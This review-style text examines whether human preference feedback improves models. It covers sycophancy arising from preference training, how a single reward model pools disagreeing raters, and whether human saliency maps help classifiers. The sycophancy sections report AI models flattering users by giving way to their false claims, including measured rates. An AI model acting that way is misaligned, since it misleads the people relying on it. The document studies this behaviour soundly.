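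For about half the pairs in OLMo 3's preference data, the developers took the "preferred" answer from a large model and the "rejected" one from a small model, without anyone judging the individual answers. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained on such pairs alone, the resulting model gave way to the user 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, it gave way 0.6% of the time. Yet the full dataset of about 260,000 pairs contained only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the model wrongly gave way. Preference training can therefore strongly amplify sycophancy even when no rater has approved of it.

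AI models supplied or judged most of the preference data for OLMo 3 and all of it for Tülu 3, so a small effect from preference training in these open models is weak evidence of what human raters would have caused. Human approval may also have influenced the models earlier, through the SFT data. Yang and colleagues note that much of this data came from commercial models that had already gone through preference training, and that they couldn't trace this influence.

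### Measurements on 2026 models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured sycophancy in 14 commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages in which an invented user makes a questionable claim, and counted how often each model failed to challenge a claim that needed it. The rates ran from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models among the lowest. Adding a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. This increase occurred without any further training, so a model's sycophancy in use isn't a direct measure of what its raters rewarded.

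Developers can reduce sycophancy, though they may overcorrect. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people approve less of a more accurate assistant. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and measured its accuracy on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing for another answer. It scored 59.6% with no special instructions, 81.9% when told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and 8.7% when told to put agreement first. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others,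 and less trustworthy than the version without special instructions.

A developer who trained on those ratings would penalise the more accurate assistant. But people didn't rate the deliberately sycophantic versions above the ordinary one, so the ratings would give no clear reason to make the model more sycophantic. The factual test was separate from the conversations, so participants may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its accuracy. A developer might be able to change the tone without making the model less accurate.

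### Bringing approval closer to the truth

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false claim. They set λ just high enough to stop agreement from rising above its starting rate:

λ = β × ln(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if this is negative

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. In the 60:40 example, λ is ln 1.5 at every β. It cancels the reward gap exactly, and agreement stays at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that meet this limit, the penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF model. It should therefore disturb the other results of training as little as possible.

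They didn't train a model this way, but earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several answers. A more basic limitation is that the developer must know when the user is wrong, and a developer who knows that could often reward the correct answer directly. The penalty also leaves in place any sycophancy the starting model had.

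Better-informed raters would address the cause of the problem. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the judgements of more people, or giving raters help. Combining judgements works only if the typical rater already tends to prefer a true answer to one that agrees with the user. If five independent raters each have a 60% chance of choosing the agreeing answer, their majority chooses it 68% of the time, compared with 32% if each has a 40% chance. Help with checking facts could make each rater more likely to choose the true answer.

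Better judgement of answers could greatly reduce sycophancy. In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and used a reward model to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An idealised judge that always preferred the truth would have done so only about 25% of the time, so the reward model often picked a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

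The covariance result is also an argument for preference training, because the same mechanism amplifies good judgement and can make a model more reliable than its raters. In the right-hand column of the table, raters choose the mistaken answer 40% of the time, but the model trained with β = 0.1 gives it less than 1% of the time. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correction on 60–70% of prompts, where stronger optimisation should help. On the remaining prompts, stronger optimisation makes the model more consistently wrong, and a developer who has only the raters' choices can't tell which prompts those are.

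## The case that the result depends on whose judgement is used

Better-informed raters would settle some disagreements, but facts can't settle how blunt a reply to an angry email should be, or whether abortion is wrong. Some researchers argue that human feedback has no single effect on a model, because raters differ and a single reward model averages out their differences. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes this argument about RLHF, which it describes as aligning models with people's average preferences and smoothing over legitimate differences between individuals and groups. If that is right, an experiment that finds a benefit from feedback has found it for one set of raters, such as OpenAI's 40 or so contractors, and other raters might have produced a different model.

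### What one reward model does with a disagreement

Suppose that 70% of raters prefer answer X to answer Y with probability 0.9, and the other 30% prefer Y with probability 0.9. The dataset doesn't record which group a rater belongs to. X then wins this share of the comparisons:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the loss in reward training is smallest when the predicted preference equals this average, with each group's preference weighted by its share of the data. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an average of 0.66 corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.663, and RLHF multiplies the odds of X by exp(0.663/β). If the model starts out giving X half the time, then after training with β = 1 it gives X 66% of the time, the same as the pooled preference. With β = 0.1, the odds rise about 760-fold and the model gives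 X about 99.9% of the time, so the minority almost never gets its preferred answer, which it got half the time before training.

The table repeats the calculation for majorities of other sizes.

| Raters who favour X | Pooled preference for X | Model gives X, β = 1 | Model gives X, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 54% | 83% |
| 60% | 58% | 58% | 96% |
| 70% | 66% | 66% | 99.9% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and traces it to the KL penalty in standard RLHF.

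The same data could also come from raters who all mildly favour X, each choosing it 66% of the time. A model that always gave X would then suit everyone fairly well. The reward model can't distinguish this population from the divided one, because the comparisons are identical.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users, most of whom come from well-off families. Those users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented figures, that the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who are poor and −1 point to everyone else. On average it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but 80% of users prefer answers without it, so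 RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how much it matters to them.

Reward training follows a voting rule called the Borda count. With enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The result can differ from majority rule. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward although most raters prefer A to B. If C had not been among the candidates, A would have come first. The majority could also get its way by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to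 40%. Raters who know how developers use their choices therefore have a reason to misreport them.

### How much raters differ

Pooling raters' judgements does little harm if they mostly agree. To find out whether they do, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants described their backgrounds and values, talked with 21 language models, often about contested topics, and scored the replies from 1 to 100. They largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided over whether a model's values matter, with an average rating of 54 and a wide spread.

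The participants' favourite models varied by region. One Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and one Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this variation may be chance, since even random samples of 100 participants gave noisy rankings. Participants also chose their own topics, and the rankings changed with the topic.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew 100 people, took the model those people rated highest, and checked how well the wider population liked it. In the American sample, all-white groups chose models that suited the population as a whole at least as well as those chosen by representative groups, but suited non-white people worse. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when participants compared replies from up to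 four models.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of differing topics by drawing every rater's prompts from the same set. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to gender-related prompts. At least two people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

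### Whose opinions reward models match

Differences between raters matter less if reward models end up matching every group's opinions equally well. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer. Elle converted the scores into percentages with the exponential rule from Bradley-Terry, then compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

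How closely a model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. In a similar test on PRISM's participants, the scores ran from 0.73 to 0.93. But the models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. They were closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and from people with more extreme political views.

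These results don't show that the raters caused the pattern. A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it may have picked up opinions before seeing any preference data. On this measure, a model that scores all answers about equally will come closest to groups whose own answers are evenly spread, even if it has learned nothing about them. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may differ.

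Elle also tried prompting the reward models to take a particular group's view, using a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question and answer about the person's background. Most models matched the target groups better without any of these prompts. A likely reason is that ordinary preference data doesn't identify the rater, so the models can't learn from it how scores should change with identity.

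*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found a similar failure in language models that rate texts. Adding a demographic profile moved all of a model's ratings up or down together, and the shift matched the group's real difference from the average for only 5 of 11 profiles. The profiles improved politeness ratings, but only because they tended to raise scores that had started too low, at 0.38 against a human average of 0.58.

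### Training the same model on different people's ratings

The most direct test is to train the same model on ratings from different groups of people. Ali and colleagues did this with seven models, training a separate copy of each for every group of raters: women, men, liberals, conservatives, white people and Black people. Each comparison used the same number of ratings from both groups. GPT-4o-mini then scored the copies' answers.

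The copies differed slightly. Those trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 4.9 points higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 4.6 points higher with white people's ratings than with Black people's. In each case, the group that had judged the original answers more harshly produced the model with the better score. GPT-4o-mini assigned these scores, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. A judge using a different definition of emotional awareness might have ranked the copies differently.

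How Ali and colleagues handled disagreement between raters had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with an untrained copy, while replacing each answer's ratings with the majority rating reduced it by 15.8. Using only answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 3.9. The larger number of ratings probably doesn't explain most of the advantage of keeping them all, because averaging them into one rating per answer worked nearly as well, at 22.9. An average still reflects a dissenting rater's view, which a majority vote discards.

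### Separate rewards

One remedy is to train separate reward models for different groups of raters instead of pooling their judgements. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that group raters by demographics or by patterns in their choices. Chakraborty and colleagues group them by choices. Their algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's choices most probable, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats. It needs a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but not that person's age or race. It sorted every user correctly after four rounds, though GPT-4 simulated the users and there were only two groups.

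In the 70:30 example, training separately on each group's judgements gives a reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of X for the majority and an equal gap in favour of Y for the minority. A chatbot that can identify the user's group can then satisfy both groups.

The logical extreme of this argument is a separate reward model for each person. Few people supply enough comparisons to train one, so developers usually describe each user as a mixture of components that all users share. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 530 participants from the original PRISM study, who returned two years later to compare four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which.

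| Version | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with the generic model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on each person's own preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on all PRISM preferences pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted with personal details | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from training on a varied group of people, and tailoring the model to the individual added only about 1.5 points. This is evidence against the view that everything depends on who the rater is. However, pooled training can hide some tailoring, because people with different tastes ask different questions, and a model can learn to answer each kind of question the way the people who usually ask it prefer.

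Both trained versions wrote longer replies, which explained much of the pooled version's advantage, and were also more sycophantic than the other versions.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A model that must give everyone the same answer still has to combine the groups' rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues train it to maximise the lowest of the groups' average rewards, minus the usual KL penalty. In the example, let each group's preferred answer score 1.1 and the other −1.1, which keeps the gap of 2.2. If the model gives X with probability q, the average rewards are

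majority: 2.2 × (q − ½)  minority: −2.2 × (q − ½)

The lower of the two is highest when both are zero, at q = ½. If the model starts out giving each answer equally often, the KL penalty is also zero at that point, so the model still gives each answer half the time after training. It would do the same if the minority were only 3% of raters, because the rule gives little weight to the size of each group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this choice of rule to the old dispute between maximising total welfare and protecting minorities from harm.

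The rule also depends on how one group's satisfaction compares with another's, which preference comparisons can't measure. Adding 1 to both of the minority's rewards leaves its Bradley-Terry preferences unchanged but makes the minority look better off, which moves the balance to q ≈ 0.73. A developer has to decide how to compare the groups' satisfaction before saying which is worst off.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. A single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy when the two groups were equal in size, but with only 42% accuracy, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times as large. Language models trained on such unbalanced data beat the starting model in only 45–46% of comparisons judged by the minority's standards. Training that protected the worst-off group raised this to 56–60%, with no loss for the majority. The evaluation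 used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The results also depend on how far the groups' wishes conflict. In a smaller test, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. If the groups wanted incompatible things, no training method could satisfy both in the same answer.

### Modelling the spread of preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep a single reward model but have it predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that

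P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that divides raters gets a large σ.

One test of this method used Anthropic data that mixed comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, and the model was not told which were which. On each kind alone, the answers themselves accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in predicted scores. On the combined data they accounted for only 53%, so the method had detected the hidden disagreement.

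A developer can train cautiously by rewarding an answer according to a score near the bottom of its range instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best cautious version. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

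This kind of caution gives any group that strongly dislikes an answer something close to a veto over it. In the 70:30 example, X and Y would both score lower, and a bland third answer that was nobody's first choice could score above them.

### Choosing a jury

Developers can also change who supplies the feedback. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used a lottery designed for selecting citizens' assemblies to draw a panel of 145 people from PRISM's raters. The panel approximately matched American adults on seven attributes, including age, ethnicity, religion and education. They trained one set of Llama models on the panel's preferences and another on those of all 1,394 raters. They trained a third set on everyone's preferences, weighting each rater by their chance of being drawn. GPT-5.2 judged how well the models' answers followed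 75 principles drawn from proposals and votes by about 1,000 American adults.

At the largest size, the panel's model beat the one trained on everyone in 61.8% of comparisons, although it used only a tenth of the data. The weighted model won just 52.0%. This difference is surprising, because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals the panel's loss averaged over every panel the lottery might draw. If representation alone explained the gain, the two methods should have done about equally well. The panel they drew may have been a lucky one. Repetition is another possible cause, since training went through the panel's small dataset about 20 times and the full dataset only twice, but the models ranked in the same order when Sana and colleagues shortened the panel's training.

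A jury corrects the mix of raters but doesn't change how the reward model pools their judgements. If 30% of the public prefer Y, a perfectly representative jury still produces a pooled preference of 0.66 for X, and a model trained with β = 0.1 still gives X 99.9% of the time. The jury also has to match the public in the respects that matter. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's American sample, and Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

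### Demographic labels and individual views

Several of these remedies treat a demographic group as if its members shared a view, but the evidence that they do is weak. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each of their six groups using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. Knowing that a rater is a woman or a conservative therefore does little to help predict how that person will judge a particular answer.

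Training a separate model for each group can leave a minority as badly off as before if the group labels don't predict preferences well. Suppose that the 30% who prefer Y make up 40% of the younger raters and 20% of the older ones, and that the two age groups are equally large. The pooled preference for X is then 0.58 among the young and 0.74 among the old. If a developer trains a separate model for each age group with β = 0.1, the younger group's model gives X 96% of the time and the older group's model almost always does, so the people who prefer Y still rarely get it.

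Dividing people into smaller groups might represent their views better, but it leaves less data for each group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fine divisions add sampling uncertainty and encourage unsupported assumptions about a group's members. Fine-tuning a model for a whole country can also fail to bring its answers closer to the views of people who live there. *Population Fidelity* (2026) measured how well models' answers represented demographic subgroups before and after fine-tuning for German culture. The match improved in 42.5% of comparisons and worsened in 49.7%. Within Germany, it improved in only 18 of 48 comparisons.

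### Disagreements that are errors

Some minority views are mistaken. If Y is the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, pooling should drive Y towards zero, and a separate reward for the 30% who believe it would preserve their error. *Position* (2026) extends this objection to values. It accepts that a single average is inadequate, but argues that developers should put a set of non-negotiable standards first, even though this would rule out many preferences that people hold. Someone then has to choose the standards, so the question of whose judgement to use comes up again.

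Other disagreements come from carelessness or indecision. In PRISM-X, participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and their top-rated conversation was also their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. If people contradict themselves this often within a few minutes, some of the variation between raters must be noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when every answer is subject to the same kind of noise, a reward model with enough data still ranks the answers by their average value.

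The remedies need a way to tell noise from real differences, and many don't have one. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Gruber and colleagues that methods for choosing varied annotators fail to separate genuine variation from annotation error. A large σ is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean that two groups hold firm and opposite views or that everyone is guessing. Asking the same raters again would help, because guesses tend to change and firm views don't. But it would not expose a firmly held mistake, because a rater will repeat it as reliably as a judgement based on their values.

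## Does showing a classifier where to look make it more accurate?

Differences between raters matter less when a task has a right answer. For example, a portrait either shows a real person or comes from an image generator, so an experimenter can check whether training a classifier with the regions people mark makes it more accurate. It is harder to tell whether a gain comes from the knowledge in those marks or only from regularisation.

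### The CYBORG loss

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021), in *CYBORG*, defined the loss for one training image in terms of two saliency maps, the human one and the model's own:

loss = α × classification loss + (1 − α) × distance between the human map and the model's map

The classification loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary training.

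The human map averages the marks of everyone who annotated the image, so a region that most of them marked has a high value. The model's map comes from its last convolutional layer, which produces a set of grids f₁, …, f_N. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. For every label, the classifier has a weight w for each pattern, which sets how much the pattern counts towards that label. The map for the correct label is

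model's map = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_N f_N

The model's map has high values wherever the image contains patterns that count towards the label. Before comparing the two maps, the program shrinks the human map to the same grid as the model's and rescales both to run from 0 to 1.

For example, a human map on a grid of only four cells might be 1, 0.5, 0, 0. Two classifiers both give the correct label a probability of 90%, so both have a classification loss of 0.105. The first has the map 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and its squared differences from the human map add up to 0.25. The second has the map 0, 0, 1, 0, and its squared differences add up to 2.25. With α = 0.5, the total losses are 0.18 and 1.18. CYBORG therefore strongly favours the first classifier, while ordinary training doesn't distinguish between them because it uses only the classification loss.

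### Faces, irises and X-rays

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, tested the method on three tasks:

- Synthetic faces: the classifier separates real portraits from generated ones. The 1,821 training images came with marks from 363 people recruited online, and most of the fakes in the test came from generators absent from the training set.
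- False irises: the classifier detects attempts to fool an eye scanner, for instance with a printed photograph or a patterned contact lens. University students and staff with no training in the task marked the 765 training images.
- Chest X-rays: the classifier detects abnormalities. An eye tracker recorded where radiologists looked on 1,988 scans.

For faces and irises, the researchers kept only the marks made by people who had classified the image correctly. They trained three standard networks, DenseNet, ResNet and Inception, ten times in each setting. DenseNet's average AUC rose from 0.528 to 0.714 on faces, from 0.881 to 0.929 on irises and from 0.734 to 0.762 on X-rays. The other two networks also improved on every task, and all nine gains were larger than the variation between runs.

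The face classifier began barely above chance, and after guidance it still ranked the wrong image higher in 29% of pairs. Much of its gain also depended on tuning. For each network and task, the researchers tried 20 values of α and five ways of measuring the distance between maps, and kept the combination that did best on separate validation images. When they used the same general-purpose setting for every network and task, DenseNet's score on faces rose only about half as much, to 0.619. It kept more of the gain on irises (0.911) and X-rays (0.756).

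The measured gain also depends on the unguided model used for comparison. *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning* (Boyd, Bowyer and Czajka, 2021) reported large gains on irises from blurring the regions that people left unmarked. In the 2024 tests, this blurring gave DenseNet an AUC of 0.890, hardly better than the 0.881 without guidance. The unguided models in the 2021 paper had trained on images with ordinary blurring, which turned out to harm their performance.

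Unguided training could match guided training on two of the tasks, but it needed 2.4 to 2.6 times as many iris images and 5.3 to 6.1 times as many X-rays. On faces, even ten times as many images were not enough. The face result fits the example of cows on grass, because more fakes from the same generators don't show which features will help detect fakes from a new one.

The marks may not be worth the effort when more labelled images are available. About five people marked each iris, and each had to highlight at least five regions. Getting one or two extra labelled images may well take less work. The eye tracker collected its data while radiologists did their normal work, so the marks took them no extra effort. But the X-rays came from a collection of 377,110 images with labels drawn from radiologists' reports, and about 12,000 of those would have been enough to match the guided model. There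 is no such collection for a rare disease or a new kind of attack on an eye scanner.

### Random, inverted and machine-made maps

Boyd and colleagues also trained the networks after replacing the human maps with random noise, inverted maps that were high where people had marked nothing, or a blob in the centre of every image. For another comparison, they used existing programs to outline the face, the iris or the area around the lungs. The table gives DenseNet's average AUC.

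| Map used in training | Faces | Irises | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.528 | 0.881 | 0.734 |
| Random noise | 0.559 | 0.889 | 0.699 |
| Inverted human map | 0.460 | 0.823 | 0.444 |
| Central blob | 0.754 | 0.848 | 0.726 |
| Machine-made outline | 0.615 | 0.900 | 0.739 |
| Human map | 0.714 | 0.929 | 0.762 |

The content of the map mattered for both irises and X-rays. Noise produced only a sixth of the gain on irises and made the X-ray classifier worse. Inverted maps gave worse results than no guidance, as one would expect if people had marked the right places.

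For faces, however, a central blob worked better than the human maps with all three networks. Boyd and colleagues explain that they had aligned and cropped the portraits, so the blob always covered the inner part of the face. The classifier evidently benefited from being directed to the middle of the picture, which one person could have specified without marking any images.

Inception's results on faces also favour regularisation as the explanation. Its AUC was 0.555 without guidance, 0.704 with human maps and 0.675 with noise, so noise produced about four-fifths of the gain from human maps. Even inverted maps raised it to 0.662. The paper's figures for ResNet and Inception on faces contradict its claim that inverted maps did worse than ordinary training on every task.

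Machine-made outlines recovered 47% of DenseNet's gain on faces, 40% on irises and 18% on X-rays. For faces, the researchers then tried finer masks that picked out the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and ears. These raised the AUC to 0.670, recovering about three-quarters of the gain from human marks. However, the researchers chose those features after seeing where people had made their marks, so the finer masks still contain human knowledge, though they take much less human effort to make.

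The noise test has two weaknesses as a control. Boyd and colleagues describe tuning α for the human maps and the outlines but not for the noise, which may have put noise at a disadvantage. Noise also differs from human marks in shape. Training with human maps pushes the classifier to concentrate on a few compact areas, while training with noise pushes it toward a scattered pattern that it may be unable to produce.

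Attempts to refine the method have had mixed results. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) noted that a classifier with two labels decides by comparing their scores, but CYBORG constrains only the map for the correct label. Training could therefore add the same pattern to both maps, which would bring the constrained map closer to the human one without changing any decision. They tried three ways of constraining the second map too. Compared with ordinary guidance, all three lowered AUC on X-rays, from 0.866 to about 0.856. On faces, two raised it from 0.602 to 0.651 and the third raised it to 0.609. On irises, the best raised it from 0.786 to 0.790, much less than the variation of about 0.09 between runs.

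These experiments did not include a model trained without guidance, so they compare ways of designing the guidance but can't show whether guidance helps. They do show how sensitive the method is to its settings. Ordinary guidance reached 0.602 on faces here, while Boyd and colleagues reached 0.714 with the same network and training images after a thorough search for good settings.

### Gains from irrelevant cues

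In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "Is this food sweet?" Models often answer from the question alone. If "no" is the usual answer in the training data, "no" is a good guess whatever the picture shows. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this by changing the mix of answers between training and testing. Among its yes/no questions, "no" is more common in training and "yes" in testing.

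Two methods, HINT and SCR, had used human cues to raise accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points. HINT measures how sensitive the correct answer's score is to each region of the image, and penalises the model if it ranks the regions differently from people. SCR penalises the model if the correct answer depends more on an unimportant region than on an important one. The models therefore seemed to have learned to use the image.

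Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested that conclusion by repeating the training with bad cues. They made irrelevant cues by subtracting each region's importance from 1, and random cues by assigning importance scores at random. The table gives their results for HINT. The last column is for models trained and tested on VQAv2, where the mix of answers is the same in training and testing.

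| Cues | VQA-CP, training accuracy | VQA-CP, test accuracy | VQAv2, accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| Random | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |

SCR followed the same pattern on VQA-CP, scoring 49.1% with human cues, 49.2% with irrelevant ones and 49.1% with random ones. Drawing new random scores on every pass through the data made no difference, so the model didn't need to use the same regions each time. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the kinds of cue.

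A useless cue can raise test accuracy by disrupting a model's bad habit. In an invented example, "no" is the right answer to 70% of yes/no questions in training but 30% in the test. A model that ignores the picture and always answers "no" therefore scores 70% in training and 30% in the test. If the cue weakens this habit until the model answers at random, it scores 50% on both. Its test accuracy rises by 20 points and its training accuracy falls by 20, although it still ignores the picture.

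The actual results look much like this. Nearly all of HINT's gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2%. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points on questions with numerical answers and by 0.3 points on all others. Training accuracy fell sharply. On VQAv2, where the old guesses remained useful, every kind of cue reduced accuracy.

Shrestha and colleagues then replaced the cues with a penalty that pushed the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. They applied it to just 1% of the training data. Test accuracy on VQA-CP reached 48.9%, slightly higher than HINT achieved with human cues. This is strong evidence that regularisation was enough to produce the gain.

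It is weaker evidence that the human cues contained nothing useful, because the totals for SCR hide a difference between types of question. With random cues, the model scored higher than with human cues on yes/no questions (74.7% to 70.3%), but lower on open questions, whose answers are neither yes or no nor a number (45.1% to 48.0%). Without any cues, it scored 47.2% on the open questions. Human cues may therefore have helped a little on open questions, where guessing is harder, even though the overall score was highest for whichever model had forgotten the most.

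Forgetting doesn't explain CYBORG's gains as easily, because Boyd and colleagues' networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on their training images with or without guidance. The human maps seem to have changed which features the networks used to fit the data.

### Stricter objectives and fairer tests

One reply to Shrestha and colleagues is that HINT and SCR made poor use of good information. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, added four objectives to the usual loss:

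- With only the marked regions visible, the model should still give the right answer.
- With only the unmarked regions visible, it should spread its probability evenly over all answers.
- Its importance scores for unmarked regions should be close to zero.
- Its importance scores overall should resemble the human ones.

The second objective discourages guessing. A model that answers "no" from the question alone is just as confident when the relevant part of the picture is missing, and the loss now penalises that confidence.

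Ying and colleagues tested the method on three datasets and included a random control, as Shrestha and colleagues had recommended. The figures below are accuracies on test questions whose mix of answers differs from that in the training data.

| Dataset | Best model without marks | VisFIS | VisFIS with random marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 39.1% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| GQA | 31.8% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
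| VQA-HAT | 29.3% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

Random marks made the model worse in this test, so the content of the marks must matter. The gap between the first two columns is the fair measure of the benefit, because the gap to the last column also includes the harm from random marks. VisFIS also improved accuracy on questions with the familiar mix of answers, by 0.8 to 3.0 points. A method that worked only by removing the model's learned guesses would have lowered accuracy on those questions. But HINT and SCR did not beat the best model without marks on any of the three datasets, which supports Shrestha and colleagues' conclusion about those two methods.

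Regularisation still accounts for part of the improvement. On CLEVR-XAI, training the model to answer with only the marked regions visible added 4.1 points by itself. Hiding random regions, which requires no marks, added 2.3 points, more than half as much. A stronger model, LXMERT, gained only 1.1 points on the same dataset.

Only VQA-HAT used marks from people, who had moved a mouse over a blurred picture to sharpen the parts they needed to answer the question. In CLEVR-XAI, a computer generated the scenes and the questions, so it could list the relevant objects exactly. GQA derived the relevant objects from the program that had written each question. The largest gains therefore show how much accurate marks can help. People's marks produced the smallest gain, 1.9 points.

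Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, blamed the conditions of the earlier experiments. These models receive a list of objects that a detection program has found in the photograph, not the photograph itself, and the program makes mistakes. If it misses a cow or labels it a horse, showing the model where to look can't help it answer "What animal is in the picture?"

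In the GQA experiments, only 30% of the training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them. The usual way of matching marks to objects caused further errors because it counted any detected object that overlapped the marked area. It selected an average of 5.4 objects per question, when only 2.6 were relevant.

Reich and Schultz corrected the object lists used in training and matched the marks by content as well as position. They still tested on the program's uncorrected output, but also reported results for the questions it had fully covered. On those questions, with a shifted mix of answers, VisFIS raised accuracy by 1.7 points without the changes to training. With them, it raised accuracy by 6.3 points, from 62.5% to 68.8%. HINT lowered accuracy by 1.1 points without the changes and raised it by 1.6 with them.

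Another of their results is better evidence against the regularisation explanation. With the object lists held fixed, all four guidance methods they tried did 0.4 to 2.4 points better on these questions when the marks picked out exactly the relevant objects than when the marks also included neighbours. If guidance worked only as a regulariser, the precision of the marks should not matter.

The corrections had no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, the dataset whose marks come from people. Its questions often require common sense, which makes it harder to tell which objects are relevant, and the available image annotations cover only 80 kinds of object. Reich and Schultz conclude that these conditions don't allow a proper test, so their evidence that accurate cues help doesn't yet extend to cues from people.

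### Highlighted words

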